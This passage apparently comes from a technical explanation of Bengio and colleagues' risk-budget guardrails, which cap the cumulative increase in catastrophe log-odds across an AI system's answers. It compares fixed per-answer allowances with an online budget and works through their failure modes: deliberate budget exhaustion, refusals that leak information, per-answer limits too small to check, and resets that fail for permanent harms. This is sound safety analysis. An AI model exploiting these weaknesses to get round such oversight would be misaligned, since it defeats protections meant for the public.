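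For a deployment of limited length, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the answers, most simply by giving each a fixed allowance. If A_safe is 1 and the system will release 100 answers, each may add at most 0.01. If the increases are additive, a starting risk of 0.001 rises to at most about 0.0027. But the guardrail would block the bank forecast of 0.10, which adds 0.38, even if the other 99 answers added nothing.

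The alternative is an online risk budget, which subtracts each answer's estimated increase from a running total. Two bank forecasts that add 0.38 each would leave 0.24 of a budget of 1, so the system would have to refuse a third such forecast. This approach wastes less of the budget on harmless answers, but what the system can answer depends on what people asked earlier. Somebody could deliberately use up the budget to stop the system from answering an important question later.

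To use any such budget, designers must show how the increases from individual answers combine, which Bengio and colleagues leave to whoever builds a concrete system. Informative refusals make this harder. If a refusal itself adds 2.20 to the log-odds, as in the bank example, the measured increase from releasing an answer is 2.20 too low, and the scaffold subtracts 2.20 too little from the budget.

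With many answers, the limit for each one may also be too small to check. If an A_safe of 1 is divided evenly among a million answers, each can add at most one millionth to the log-odds. For a catastrophe with a probability of 0.001, that changes the probability by about one in a billion, which is probably far smaller than the error in any realistic estimate.

Bengio and colleagues leave other schemes to future work, including one that resets the budget after each episode. This could suit harms that fade, such as a rumour about a bank that people forget within a month, but not a weapon recipe, which stays public after the reset. With a budget of 1 each month and effects that never fade, a year of permitted answers could raise a risk of 0.001 to more than 0.99.
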